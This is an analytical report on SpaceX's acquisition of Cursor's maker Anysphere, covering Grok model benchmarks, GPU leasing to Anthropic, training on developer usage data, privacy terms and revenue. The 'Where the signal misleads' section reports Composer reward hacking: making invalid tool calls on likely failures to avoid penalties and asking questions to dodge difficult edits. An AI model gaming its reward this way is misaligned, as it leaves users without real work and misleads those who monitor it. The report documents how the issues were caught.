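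More chips help least with choosing tasks, building realistic test environments and deciding what to reward. If the scoring is faulty, as it was when Composer started filling comments with its reasoning, a larger cluster only makes the model learn the bad habit faster. Software can also limit the chips' performance. In December Musk said that his team had spent six to eight months rewriting the programs for training, reinforcement learning and inference, with help from engineers who had worked on Starlink and Starship. So for much of 2026, Colossus was probably running on software that SpaceX considered worth replacing.

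Anysphere could have rented GPUs elsewhere, but IDC's *SpaceX, Cursor, and the Race to Build the Best Coding LLM* (2026) argued that ordinary cloud companies couldn't guarantee thousands of chips running together for weeks. Building its own data center would have been slow because agreements with electricity companies take years to negotiate, so on this view Anysphere mainly gained time.

### Grok 4.5

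The first joint model, Grok 4.5, was released on 8 July. SpaceX's AI unit supplied the base model, V9, and most of the hardware. IANS's *Grok 4.5 enters private testing at SpaceX, Tesla* (2026) reported that V9 had 1.5 trillion parameters, three times as many as the model Grok users on X were then using. Cursor contributed data for a further round of training and said it had partnered with SpaceX on the training itself. NeuronFeed put Cursor's data at trillions of tokens.

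Cursor's role in the base model is less clear. Machine Heart's *Cursor Unveils 1.5‑Trillion‑Parameter Model Trained on 100K GPUs After Musk’s Acquisition* reported that Truell, Anysphere's chief executive, told a company conference in June about a new model with roughly 1.5 trillion parameters, pretrained on more than 100,000 GPUs. The matching size suggests that this was V9. But Musk had first mentioned V9 in late May, only about five weeks after the partnership became public, so xAI had probably started training it alone. Constellation Research's *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5* gave a smaller figure, "tens of thousands" of Nvidia's GB300 GPUs, which may refer to a different stage of the work.

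SpaceX charged $2 per million tokens read and $6 per million written for Grok 4.5. Quartz (2026) compared this with $5 and $25 for Anthropic's Opus 4.8, and $1 and $6 for GPT-5.6 Luna, one of OpenAI's cheaper models. Grok 4.5 was therefore far cheaper per token than Opus 4.8, but not the cheapest option. SpaceX also said that Grok 4.5 needed about half as many tokens as comparable models.

*SpaceXAI and Cursor's first joint AI model could ship today* (Constantin, 2026) reported, citing an internal memo, that the companies had postponed the launch by a few days to make the model more efficient and hoped to compete in some respects with Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Constellation Research rated the model on par with Opus 4.8. But it did not beat the largest and newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI, and it scored 56 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, five points below GPT-5.6 Sol.

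### Grok 4.6 and Grok 4.7

Grok 4.6 followed five weeks later, on 12 August, at the same price. SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.6* (2026) describes a longer round of supplemental training than Grok 4.5's, with better engineering data and a better training recipe, but does not mention a new base model. Grok 4.5 generated many of the worked examples for Grok 4.6, and automatic checks removed the bad ones. Reinforcement learning then covered office work, web development and computer-aided design as well as general coding. SpaceX did not separate Cursor's contribution from its own, and had little reason to once the purchase closed two days after the release.

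Grok 4.6 scored 61 on the Artificial Analysis index, behind Anthropic's Opus 5 at 63 and Fable 5 at 62, according to 第一财经's *Grok 4.6一夜追平OpenAI，马斯克打了一场翻身仗* (2026). It cost 84 cents per task on the index, and no other model offered a better combination of score and price. The previous version, Grok 4.3, ranked seventeenth in May.

Grok 4.6 also took first place on CursorBench when SpaceX let it spend longer on each problem. It scored 70.8%, compared with 70.5% for Fable 5, 70.0% for Opus 5 and 67.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Grok 4.6 tops CursorBench at $2.81 per task, far below rivals* (2026). The lead over Fable is too small to mean much, because even on a test with 1,000 tasks, chance alone would typically move a score of 70% by about 1.4 points. The difference in cost is more convincing, at $2.81 per task for Grok and $17.32 for Fable.

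Grok 4.7, released on 21 September, had a new, larger base model. SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.7* (2026) also reports a longer run of reinforcement learning, weighted toward problems that take many hours. SpaceX again kept the price at $2 and $6. The company listed GPT-5.6 Sol at $4 and $20. 第一财经 had reported $5 and $30 in August, so OpenAI had apparently cut its price.

The table gives SpaceX's published scores on coding tests, in percent. For DeepSWE, a test of software engineering tasks, SpaceX's August and September scores for the same model differ by less than a percentage point. The table uses the September score where a model has both.

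| Test | Grok 4.5 | Grok 4.6 | Grok 4.7 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Fable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CursorBench 3.2 | 66.7 | 69.9 | – | 67.2 | 70.5 (Fable 5) |
| CursorBench 4.0 | – | 40.4 | 46.3 | 41.7 | 51.8 (Fable 5.1) |
| DeepSWE 1.1 | 54.0 | 65.2 | 71.0 | 72.7 | 70.0 (Fable 5.1) |
| FrontierCode 1.1 | 56.6 | 61.3 | – | 60.6 | 63.6 (Fable 5) |
| Terminal-Bench 3.0 | 15.7 | 26.0 | – | 34.6 | 34.1 (Fable 5) |
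| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | – | 20.3 | 38.0 | 37.3 | 57.9 (Fable 5.1) |

Each Grok model is clearly better than the one before. How Grok compares with rivals depends heavily on the test, and in August it did better on CursorBench than on Terminal-Bench. Anysphere designed CursorBench around work done in Cursor, and SpaceX trained Grok partly on Cursor data, so Grok may have an advantage there even if it has never seen the questions. On Terminal-Bench, Grok 4.7 closed most of the gap with OpenAI but still trailed Fable 5.1 by almost 20 points.

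Grok's main advantage is still its price. At list prices, the tax fix, with 500,000 tokens read and 10,000 written, would cost about $0.28 with Composer 2.5, $1.06 with Grok 4.7, $2.20 with GPT-5.6 Sol and $5.50 with Fable 5.1. These figures assume that every model uses the same number of tokens and ignore discounts for repeated text. At these prices, the new models made Cursor cheaper only for developers who would otherwise have used Claude or GPT. For developers satisfied with Composer, Grok is more capable but more expensive.

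### Grok and the newest rivals

In November, at least seven weeks after Grok 4.7 came out, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. SpaceX had compared Grok 4.7 with their predecessors, so the published results on shared tests are one version behind. The results include GPT-6 Astra only for office work and electrical engineering. For coding, SpaceX used the older GPT-5.6 Sol, so that comparison shows little about how Grok compares with OpenAI's best model.

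On GDPval, a test of professional tasks in which judges compare two models' work, Fable 5.1 scored 1,735, Grok 4.7 scored 1,695 and GPT-6 Astra scored 1,542. The scores follow the Elo system from chess, and if its usual formula applies, judges would prefer Fable's work to Grok's about 56% of the time and Grok's to Astra's about 71% of the time. This is a good result for Grok, but GDPval tests work on office documents more than software.

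On November 10th, a user on X asked Musk whether Grok 4.8, the next version, could beat Anthropic's Opus 5.5. Musk said it could not and called Opus 5.5 a masterpiece. This is strong evidence that Grok 4.8 is behind Opus 5.5, since Musk has every commercial reason to claim the opposite. If so, Grok 4.7 is very probably behind Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest public model.

SpaceX's releases had also slowed. In June Musk had promised models "completely trained from scratch" every month for the rest of the year. SpaceX described only one of the models it released over the next five months, Grok 4.7, as having a new base. Grok 4.8 was still in testing in early December. Grok 5, the much larger model training at Colossus II, was originally due in the first quarter of 2026. In August Musk planned to release it by the end of the year, according to *What Is Grok 5?* (Anna, 2026). His latest estimate,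 on 10 November, was another two or three months, which would mean early 2027.

### Whether computing power was the missing input

Anysphere was probably limited by computing power. It had a method that worked, evidence that the method would work better with more computing power, and a base model that it could not have afforded to train itself. IDC argued in June that a company without enough GPUs may have good methods "but no way to apply them" at the necessary scale.

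xAI had Colossus throughout the period when Grok was falling behind in coding, which suggests that computing power alone isn't enough. Between May and August, SpaceX's AI unit gained a larger base model, Cursor's data, help from Cursor's engineers and more reinforcement learning, while its management was also changing. The results can't show which of these changes mattered most.

The step from Grok 4.5 to 4.6 is more informative because the base model apparently stayed the same. Grok gained five points on the Artificial Analysis index and about 11 on DeepSWE in five weeks. Those gains came from what SpaceX did after pretraining, such as improving the data and the worked examples. This took computing power too, but Anysphere's engineers had been doing the same kind of work on Composer. Grok 4.7 had a larger base model, and its score improved most on Terminal-Bench, by almost 18 points. The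 larger model may not be the main cause, since SpaceX had also shifted training toward very long tasks, and Terminal-Bench consists of them.

Moonshot's Kimi K3, a successor to the model Composer is built on, scored 60 on the Artificial Analysis index in August, one point below Grok 4.6, at the same cost per task. American export controls restrict the chips that Chinese companies such as Moonshot can buy, so it presumably had much less computing power than SpaceX. If computing power determined the ranking, the gap should have been far wider.

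IDC also thought that Anysphere could beat the larger companies because it trained for coding alone, while Anthropic and OpenAI had to balance coding against writing and other skills. The joint models lost that advantage because SpaceX trained Grok 4.7 for office documents as well as code, and published its scores on legal work and clinical reasoning. Grok 4.7 scored 19.6% on the legal test, well ahead of Fable 5.1's 6.7%, but this does little for someone writing software in Cursor. A broader model can earn money from more customers, which may suit SpaceX better than it suits Cursor.

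### Renting Colossus to Anthropic

SpaceX agreed in May to lease computing capacity to Anthropic, only weeks after Anysphere complained of having too little. The lease covers capacity in both Colossus and Colossus II, and Anthropic paid a reduced fee in May and June, according to the prospectus passage that Willison (2026) highlighted. At the full rate of $1.25 billion a month from July, the rent would total almost $44 billion by the end of the term. But either company can end the agreements with 90 days' notice, so SpaceX can count on only about $3.75 billion at any time.

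Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX’s IPO filing* argued that the deal brought in money from "dormant capacity" and proved that the data centres were a valuable business whether or not Grok succeeded. It cited an earlier draft of the prospectus, which put the first two Colossus II clusters at $2.7 million per megawatt, about a quarter of the usual cost. From this it calculated that SpaceX would recover its AI infrastructure spending in under a month.

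That calculation is hard to believe. SpaceX's AI segment spent $7.7 billion on equipment and construction in the first quarter of 2026, which is more than six months of Anthropic's rent. The figure of $2.7 million per megawatt probably covers buildings, power and cooling but not GPUs, which are usually the largest expense. A payback period based on rent also has to account for electricity and staff. Still, the rent of $15 billion a year slightly exceeds the $14 billion in cash that the AI segment used up in 2025.

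Some evidence supports the claim that the capacity was spare. While Anthropic was renting the GPUs, SpaceX released three models in under eleven weeks and was also training Grok 5. If Grok 4.5 needed only tens of thousands of GPUs, the 325,000 that Anthropic rents are far more than the joint team required for one model. xAI had also lost so many senior researchers that it may not have had enough good experiments to run.

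Whether capacity is spare, though, depends on what else the company could do with it. By the rough calculation above, 325,000 GPUs no faster than an H100 could complete a training run ten times the size of Composer 2.5's in about 36 days. SpaceX earns about $1.5 billion in rent over the same period. By keeping the tenant, it has judged that the rent is worth more than an extra model of that size every five weeks, or than the hundreds of smaller experiments that would help it improve Grok 5. This would have been a strange choice if computing power had still been the main constraint in May, but it makes more sense if SpaceX was by then limited more by people, data and software.

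Who rents the GPUs also matters, because each one Anthropic rents helps it train the next Claude or serve more customers. If large clusters are as scarce as IDC says, a refusal by SpaceX would at least have slowed Anthropic down, though SpaceX could reply that Anthropic would have found the capacity elsewhere.

In June, IDC put Cursor's run-rate revenue at about $2.6 billion. SpaceX was due to earn almost six times as much from renting computers to Anthropic, and Cursor still had to pay for the models its customers used out of its revenue.

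## Developer usage data as training material

SpaceX can get records of how programmers use Cursor only by owning the tool or making a deal with its owner. In its *S-1/A*, the prospectus amendment of 1 June, SpaceX called these records "valuable developer interaction data" and gave as examples the prompts that developers type, the rounds of revision that follow and their decisions about how to structure software. It expected the data to improve Grok. Anysphere had already trained its own models on such records, and the results it published were positive but modest. It has permission to train on only part of the data that passes through Cursor.

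### From an editing session to a training signal

If the developer with the Norwegian tax error has agreed to share data, the June 2026 version of Cursor's *Data Use & Privacy Overview* lets Anysphere store the prompt, code from the project and "editor actions", and train its models on them. Editor actions presumably include accepting a change, undoing it and typing over it. The editor turns these actions into signals, which Anysphere's servers gather from many sessions and feed into training.

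Training can make the model more likely to repeat the kind of steps that led to a fix the developer kept, and less likely to repeat those that led to a fix the developer threw away. A fix that the developer partly rewrites is harder to score but contains more information, because the final version shows what the model should have written. The prompt and the project could also become a new training exercise.

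Anysphere can also train on whole sessions as text, without scoring them. According to Cursor's *Grok 4.5 vorgestellt*, the launch page for the first joint model, training included "trillions of tokens of Cursor data" from developers' real work with agents. This resembles continued pretraining, but the text can include the failed attempts that finished code in a public repository usually leaves out. For example, a session might show an agent opening the wrong file, reading an error message and trying something else, which is the kind of work a coding agent has to do.

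### Learning from accepted and rejected suggestions

Anysphere's first published results concern Tab, Cursor's autocomplete model, which predicts the programmer's next edit. The programmer presses the Tab key to accept a suggestion or keeps typing to ignore it. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain) reports that Tab was handling more than 400 million requests a day in September 2025.

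Many of Tab's suggestions were unwanted and distracting. GitHub Copilot, a competing tool, had addressed this problem with a small separate model that scored suggestions. In 2022 a programmer who examined Copilot found that this model used 11 facts about the situation, such as the programming language and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion. Copilot hid any suggestion that scored below 15%. Anysphere instead trained Tab itself to show nothing when a suggestion was likely to fail.

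In a simplified version of Cursor's method, the model receives a reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the programmer will accept a suggestion with probability p, the expected reward for showing it is 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25. The model should therefore show a suggestion with a 40% chance of being accepted, which has an expected reward of 0.15, but not one with a 10% chance, which has an expected reward of −0.15. The real reward also depends on the length of the suggestion and on further edits elsewhere in the code.

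Training then applies a standard result called the policy gradient theorem:

∇J = E[R × ∇ log π(a|s)]

Here π(a|s) is the probability that the model makes suggestion a when the project is in state s, R is the reward, J is the average reward, and E is an average over the current model's suggestions. ∇ is the direction in which to adjust the parameters so that a quantity rises fastest. Training adjusts the parameters to make a suggestion more likely if its reward was positive and less likely if it was negative.

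The average has to cover suggestions from the current model, because an updated model makes different suggestions and earlier clicks no longer measure its behaviour. Anysphere therefore released a new version, collected developers' reactions to it and updated it again, in a cycle of 1.5 to 2 hours.

The resulting Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If that is a relative increase, users accepted about as many suggestions as before but had fewer unwanted ones to ignore. For example, if the old model made 100 suggestions and users accepted 30, the new one would make 79 and users would still accept about 30, leaving 49 to ignore instead of 70.

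Other developers can copy the method. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes a reproduction using Continue, an open-source coding assistant. The team modified Continue slightly to report a suggestion as accepted when the user pressed Tab, and as rejected when the user did something else or let ten seconds pass. These reports served directly as rewards, with no second model to estimate what people like. The ten-second rule is crude, since a user who reads a long suggestion for twelve seconds and then accepts it is counted as rejecting it. But if a small modification is enough to collect the signal, Anysphere's advantage is mainly its large number of users.

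### Composer's five-hour cycle

Anysphere later applied the same idea to Composer. This was harder because an agent takes many actions before the user reacts. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes the process. Anysphere gives users a version of the model and collects billions of tokens from their sessions. It converts their reactions into rewards, uses these to adjust the model, and tests the new version on CursorBench and other task sets. If the new version is not noticeably worse on any of them, Anysphere releases it. A full cycle takes about five hours.

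Composer does most of its training in a simulated copy of Cursor that reproduces files, commands and tests quite accurately. Users who write vague prompts, change their minds or lose patience are much harder to simulate. Anysphere could have another model play the user, but that model would make its own mistakes. Live sessions avoid this problem because the users are real.

Anysphere measured the benefit for Composer 1.5 with an A/B test, which gives different users different versions and compares the results. The model's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and the delay before a response fell by 10.3%. The first two gains are small. If 80 of every 100 edits stayed in the code before, a relative increase of 2.28% would add fewer than two more. Such gains might accumulate with each new cycle, but the published test doesn't show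 whether they do.

These results are still useful because they measure what customers did in their own projects, which a benchmark can only approximate. But they come from a small, cheap model that Anysphere could update several times a day. Cursor's launch page for Grok 4.5 mentions reinforcement learning on difficult, realistic problems but not updates from live use. Repeating the process with a model as large as Grok would cost more and require many developers to choose it.

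### Where the signal misleads

Because a computer can test code, training doesn't have to rely on the developer's opinion alone. Few comparable checks exist for a marketing plan.

But tests check only the cases someone thought to include. Norway charges 25% value added tax on most goods and 15% on food. Suppose the model fixes the checkout by charging 25% on every Norwegian order, and the two failing tests both involve shoes. The tests now pass, the developer accepts the change and it stays in the code, so the fix looks successful by every signal available that day, even though it overcharges tax on food.

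Jackson and colleagues wrote that Composer usually gets feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, but some mistakes take much longer to find. An accountant might notice only three weeks later that an edit made a shop overcharge for food. At one update every five hours, Anysphere would have released about 100 newer versions by then. The request to fix the mistake may look unrelated to the original edit, and may come from a different developer. Checking whether an edit survives is better than counting clicks on "accept", but it still depends on someone noticing the error.

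The model can also learn to earn rewards without doing better work, a problem known as reward hacking. Anysphere at first discarded any example in which Composer made an invalid tool call, such as a badly formed request to read a file. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because discarded examples carried no penalty. Anysphere fixed this by counting such calls as failures.

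In another case, Composer began asking the developer questions to put off difficult edits. Part of the reward depended on the quality of its edits, so asking a question carried less risk than changing the code, and Composer edited less and less often. Some of the questions may have been sensible, which made the problem harder to spot. Anysphere caught it by monitoring how often Composer edited code, then changed the reward.

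Jackson and colleagues argued that cheating is harder to get away with in live use, because real users complain when the work isn't done, while in a simulation a cheating model gets a higher score. This is convincing for failures that users notice, such as a missing edit, but less so for the tax error, because the developer was happy with the result. Training on user approval could reward code that looks right to a busy person, so live feedback works best together with thorough tests and later checks.

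### Data that Anysphere may not use

The most important restriction is Privacy Mode, a setting that bars Anysphere and its model suppliers from training on a user's code. Cursor's *Privacy and data*, a help page from November, states that the mode is on by default for teams and that administrators can stop employees from switching it off. Each request to Cursor's servers is marked to show whether the setting is on.

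Individuals choose whether to allow training when they open an account. Cursor's privacy policy rules out training on what they type or on the model's suggestions unless they have "explicitly agreed", as quoted in *Explicit Consent Training Exception* by ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes to companies' terms. But users can agree by accident, as Martisiute (2026) admitted doing in *Cursor AI Privacy Settings Guide*.

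Companies that buy Cursor for their staff have separate contracts. The public privacy policy does not apply when Anysphere handles data on their behalf, according to ConductAtlas' *Cursor Privacy Policy*, so a company can negotiate stricter terms. SpaceX therefore cannot gain the right to train on these companies' code just by changing the public policy.

In May, Cursor's *Privacy and Data Governance* listed zero-retention contracts with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, which bar them from storing Privacy Mode users' data or training on it. xAI was an outside supplier then, but SpaceX now controls both sides of the agreement between Anysphere and xAI, so large customers' own contracts with Anysphere protect them better than that agreement does.

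Zero retention also has exceptions. It does not apply to developers who use their own account with a model supplier. A few models require storage, though administrators must approve those models first. Suppliers may also keep text that their abuse detectors flag.

Cursor has given conflicting information about Grok Bot, an agent that some Cursor subscribers can use. In August, yu-iskw asked on Cursor's forum, in *Privacy and Term of Use of Grok Bot with Cursor account*, whether Grok Bot had anything like Privacy Mode. A reply said that Cursor's Privacy Mode covered it. But the November help page promises this coverage only for the editor and says that Grok Bot has "its own data flows".

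### Changes to the data terms since April

Cursor stated in its February 2026 entry in the app directory of Slack, a workplace chat service, that data from users with Privacy Mode off was "never for third-party training". Grok 4.5, trained partly on Cursor data, came out on 8 July, five weeks before SpaceX owned Anysphere. Cursor described it as a model "we trained jointly with SpaceXAI", so Anysphere can argue that it was training its own model. Developers who had shared data because of the February statement might reasonably object that SpaceX was still a third party.

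In June, Anysphere removed Privacy Mode (Legacy), an older setting under which it had promised that nobody would store a user's code at all. It also added the exception for abuse detection.

The next revision came on 15 July, a week after the Grok 4.5 release. ConductAtlas (2026) compared the two texts and found that Anysphere had added SpaceXAI to the suppliers whose retention policies users should read. Anysphere had also deleted a statement that suppliers might receive prompts when a user with Privacy Mode off chose their models, and a footnote exempting accounts created before 15 October 2025. Because Anysphere removed both, the change does not prove that it began sharing data from older accounts, but those users lost a written assurance. An automated summary in ConductAtlas' *Cursor Data Use & Privacy Overview* still listed the exemption in September, so either Anysphere had restored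 it or the summary was out of date.

On 29 August, two weeks after the purchase closed, Anysphere removed its description of what happens when Cursor indexes a project. Indexing turns pieces of code into embeddings, lists of numbers that help the harness find relevant files. In the old text, Anysphere promised that the readable code would cease to exist after each request and disclosed that it might store the embeddings and file names. ConductAtlas' *Cursor Data Use & Privacy Overview* (2026) rated the removal as moderately negative for users.

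Embeddings can sometimes reveal the code behind them. Cursor's May guide said that nobody could turn them back into source code, but a year earlier Willison (2025) had quoted Cursor's own security notes, which acknowledged that researchers had reversed embeddings in some cases. The August deletion may have an innocent explanation, such as a change in how indexing works, because Anysphere also removed the word "indexing" from a description of what its servers do that day.

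These revisions made the terms less informative, but the version dated 3 September kept the main promise, which was not to train on customer data with Privacy Mode on. The purchase may have changed more than the revisions did. According to ConductAtlas' *Affiliate Personal Data Sharing*, the privacy policy already allowed Anysphere to share personal data with affiliates, including any company that controls it. SpaceX has been one of those affiliates since 14 August.

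Developers who don't trust SpaceX can switch on Privacy Mode and keep using Cursor, which leaves SpaceX with the customer but without the training data. SpaceX damaged that trust in July through Grok Build, then xAI's own coding agent. Willison (2026) reported in *xai-org/grok-build, now open source* that users had discovered that running it in a folder could upload the entire folder to xAI's storage. One user said that it had taken passwords, documents and family photos. xAI disabled the feature, and Musk promised to delete everything it had uploaded. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Grok’s CLI caught uploading all your local files to the cloud* contrasted this with Cursor, which did not keep users' codebases on its servers. Cursor has since been renamed Grok Build, as Bonifacic (2026) reported in *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*.

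### How much data is left

In May 2025, about half of Cursor's users had Privacy Mode on. Cursor's security page later put the figure at "more than 50%", according to the forum thread *Grok-Code-Fast-1 Data Retention/Training Policy (Free Period)*. These figures are old, and they count users rather than traffic. Someone who runs agents all day produces far more data than someone who opens Cursor once a week.

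If 90% of company traffic and half of individual traffic fall under Privacy Mode, Anysphere may train on 34% of all traffic when companies produce 40% of it, 26% when they produce 60%, and 18% when they produce 80%. These assumptions are guesses, but a usable share of between a sixth and a third seems plausible, and it would shrink as Cursor sold more to companies.

The claim that Grok 4.5 trained on trillions of tokens of Cursor data is believable, because even a small share of Cursor's traffic is a lot of text. If each five-hour cycle for Composer collected only two billion tokens, a year of continuous cycles would yield 3.5 trillion, nearly a quarter of what Moonshot used to train Kimi K2.

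Much of that text may be repeated, since the harness keeps resending the same files. In the tax example, only about 2% of the tokens are new output. At that ratio, a model would have written about 60 billion of three trillion tokens. Cursor doesn't say whether it removed repeated text before counting.

The remaining data is also skewed. It comes mostly from individuals and from companies that have not insisted on privacy, so it probably includes many small projects and little from banks or car makers. SpaceX wants to sell to large companies and named architecture decisions as one of the data's attractions, but it is least likely to see the codebases where those decisions are most complicated.

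The developer's choice of model limits the data further. Anysphere's live training needs reactions to the current version of the model it is training. If the developer chose Claude for the tax fix, the reaction is to Claude's work and can't train Composer or Grok in the same way. Anysphere could still learn from the prompt and the developer's own corrections, but its suppliers' terms restrict how it may use their models' output.

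SpaceX could get more suitable data by steering developers toward Grok, but it would get no more data from any who left Cursor as a result. Granda warned that ending the free choice of models could alienate the users who make Cursor valuable.

### How exclusive the advantage is

Anthropic and OpenAI can learn from their own coding agents in the same way. Claude Code's run-rate revenue at the start of 2026 was already about the same as Cursor's in June. Revenue is only a rough guide to usage, but Anthropic clearly had plenty of coding sessions to learn from. All reactions to Claude Code also concern Claude models, whereas some of Cursor's data concerns competitors' models.

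Anthropic and OpenAI face privacy limits too. By default, OpenAI does not train on content from customers on its ChatGPT business plans, according to its *Data governance and compliance*. SpaceX therefore has neither a special disadvantage with large companies nor special access to their code.

Cursor has data that its rivals lack. Its users switch between Claude, GPT, Grok and Composer, sometimes within the same project, so Anysphere can see where one model fails and another succeeds. This could help SpaceX decide what to train Grok to do, even without copying other models' answers. But collecting this data depends on rivals continuing to supply their models. OpenAI gave notice in August that it would stop, partly because it was not confident that SpaceX would respect its terms.

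Synthetic tasks can replace some of the usage data. A company can remove a feature from a working program, train a model to restore it, and use the program's tests to check the result. Anysphere relied heavily on such tasks for Composer 2.5, even though it could also learn from Cursor's users. But a model learns little from synthetic tasks about how people phrase requests or when they would rather answer a question than have the model guess.

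It is also unclear how much Cursor's data helped Grok. Training the same base model with and without the data would show this directly, but Cursor published no such comparison when it launched Grok 4.5. SpaceX released the model without a model card, a document describing how a model was trained and tested, as Handy AI's *Model Drop* noted. Grok's gains that summer don't settle the question, because so much else changed at the same time.

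Autobound argued that buying a coding tool is a faster and safer way to get such data than trying to imitate it, but that Cursor could lose the trust of the developers who supply the data. SpaceX trained Grok 4.5 on Cursor data while it held only an option to buy the company, which weakens the first claim. Ownership adds continued access, for as long as enough developers use Cursor with Privacy Mode off.

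## Cursor's users and sales to companies

SpaceX would need to find buyers for Grok even if the model were much better. Large companies usually check a new coding tool's security, negotiate a contract and wait for their programmers to get used to it before spending much on it. About 50,000 businesses already used Cursor by the end of 2025, and SpaceX became a supplier to all of them at once when it bought Anysphere. They could still choose Claude or GPT inside Cursor, or stop using Cursor.

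### How large Cursor was

Published figures for Cursor's revenue appear to conflict, mainly because they cover different dates and groups of customers. Nearly all are run rates, which can be far higher than what a fast-growing company earned over the past year.

Everest Group's *SpaceX-Cursor deal amid the vertical integration wars* (2026) dates Cursor's first $100 million to January 2025 and its first $1 billion to November 2025. Asplund put the figure at $1.2 billion at the end of 2025 and about $4 billion by June 2026. (The article dates the $4 billion to 2025, which must be a slip, since the same sentence gives $1.2 billion for the end of that year.) If growth was steady between those two dates, Cursor passed $2 billion in March 2026.

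On the day SpaceX announced the merger agreement, Sophia and Soni (2026), in *SpaceX to buy AI coding startup Cursor for US$60 billion*, reported a lower figure of about $2.6 billion. This was annualised revenue from businesses, based on data the company gave Reuters, and excluded individual subscribers. IDC's figure for Cursor's run-rate revenue that month was also $2.6 billion and probably covered only businesses too. If Asplund's total is right, businesses supplied about 65% of Cursor's revenue and individuals supplied the other $1.4 billion.

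SpaceX's first results after the purchase support the higher total. Cursor added $608 million in revenue between the closing on 14 August and 30 September, according to Ehsan (2026), in *The Cursor Name Is Gone. SpaceX Just Renamed It Grok Build*. This 48-day total works out to $4.6 billion a year. If Cursor's total had been only $2.6 billion in June, its monthly growth would have had to rise from about 15% to more than 20% over the summer.

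User numbers are older and less precise. Contrary Research reported over a million daily users in December 2025, along with the 50,000 businesses. Revenue of $1.4 billion a year from individual subscribers would be about $117 million a month, or 5.8 million subscriptions at $20. The number of users may have grown a lot in six months, but many individuals were probably also paying for more expensive plans or extra usage.

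Revenue of $2.6 billion a year from 50,000 business customers averages $52,000 each, enough to pay for about 108 programmers at $40 per person per month. The average was probably lower, because the number of customers must have grown by June. A few very large companies presumably paid much more than the rest.

By June 2025, half of the Fortune 500 were Cursor customers, according to Contrary Research. GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's coding assistant, served 90% of the Fortune 500 a month later, so at least 40% must have had both. Either figure can include companies that bought the tool for only one small team. Buying Cursor therefore gave SpaceX access to many large companies, but it often has to compete there with a tool they already pay for.

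### Cursor's rivals and xAI's own sales

Asplund's revenue figures for the main coding tools come from different months, and the oldest is from 2024.

| Product | Owner | Run-rate revenue | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor | Anysphere, now part of SpaceX | about $4 billion | June 2026 |
| Claude Code | Anthropic | $2.5 billion | February 2026 |
| Codex | OpenAI | $1 billion | January 2026 |
| Devin and Windsurf | Cognition | $492 million | April 2026 |
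| GitHub Copilot | Microsoft | $400 million | November 2024 |

Cursor's figure in the table is larger only because it includes four more months of very fast growth, so the table should not be read as a ranking. Claude Code overtook Cursor in late 2025, according to Asplund, and was still well ahead in February, when Cursor had not yet reached $2 billion. Claude Code had reached $2.5 billion within a year of its release, so it had probably grown a great deal by June too.

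Copilot had over 20 million users in July 2025, but that figure is too old to compare with the others. It may also include people who rarely open the tool, so it isn't comparable to Cursor's million daily users.

xAI had nothing on this scale. The segment of SpaceX that contains xAI and X had revenue of $3.2 billion in 2025. jmaietta (2026), in *Financial Review*, an unofficial restatement of the prospectus figures, splits this into $1.84 billion from advertising and $1.36 billion from "AI solutions and infrastructure". Asplund estimated that only about $500 million of the second amount came from xAI's AI products and that the rest came from X. On that estimate, Cursor brought SpaceX more revenue in 48 days than Grok had in the whole of 2025.

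Little of the Grok revenue can have come from large companies. xAI had products for them, Grok Enterprise and xAI Gov, but *SpaceX's $28,500,000,000,000 TAM*, by capefearadvisors, described both as early-stage with no disclosed revenue. SpaceX told investors in May that its AI business was "in a relatively early stage" and that its strategy for the business was still developing.

SpaceX already had business customers through Starlink, which earned $4.2 billion from companies and governments in 2025, according to jmaietta's restatement. But at an airline or shipping company, the people who buy satellite internet are usually not the people who choose programmers' tools, so Starlink's sales staff could not easily have sold Grok as well.

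Anysphere had started building a sales operation for business customers in early 2025. Contrary Research reported that between 4,000 and 5,000 companies asked for business access to Cursor that February, and that Anysphere hired the staff of the start-up Koala in July to strengthen its sales to companies. Programmers adopt Cursor themselves and their employers then ask for a contract, which is an unusually easy way to enter the business market. SpaceX would have had trouble doing the same with Grok, which few programmers were using.

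### The $22.7 trillion market

Two days after SpaceX announced its option on Cursor, Reuters' *Exclusive-SpaceX conquered the stars, now eyes bigger opportunity in AI* (2026) reported that SpaceX had told investors business customers were by far its largest opportunity. SpaceX's prospectus put the market for business applications of AI at $22.7 trillion. It also listed much smaller markets, including one of $760 billion for consumer AI subscriptions (Fortune, 2026).

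These figures are estimates of a total addressable market, which is the revenue a company would earn if it won every possible customer. The usual method is to multiply the number of possible customers by a price. For example, capefearadvisors came close to SpaceX's $870 billion estimate for satellite broadband by multiplying about 1.75 billion households outside China and Russia by $42 a month, which gives $882 billion a year. The calculation includes households that already have cheap, fast internet and no reason to switch.

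The enterprise estimate seems to have a different origin. Among SpaceX's listed sources, capefearadvisors found a report by the Digital Cooperation Organization, an intergovernmental body. The report estimated the world's digital economy at about $22.7 trillion, including online shopping, telecommunications, digital banking and streaming, as well as software. Capefearadvisors inferred that SpaceX used this figure, and the inference is persuasive because the numbers match.

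If so, SpaceX counted far more than companies spend on software. If the online shop with the Norwegian tax error sells a pair of shoes for $100 and spends 50 cents of that on software, the whole sale belongs to the digital economy, but an AI company selling to the shop can compete only for the 50 cents. According to capefearadvisors, conventional forecasts for all enterprise software in 2030 range from $1.1 trillion to $1.4 trillion, so SpaceX's figure is 16 to 20 times larger. SpaceX didn't say which year its estimate was for.

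An estimate of the market for AI agents can reasonably go beyond software budgets. An agent that does an accountant's work could earn some of what companies now spend on wages, which is much more than they spend on software. But the size of the digital economy is not a good measure of that market either, because it includes the full value of businesses that no AI supplier could replace and leaves out office work in industries that are not digital.

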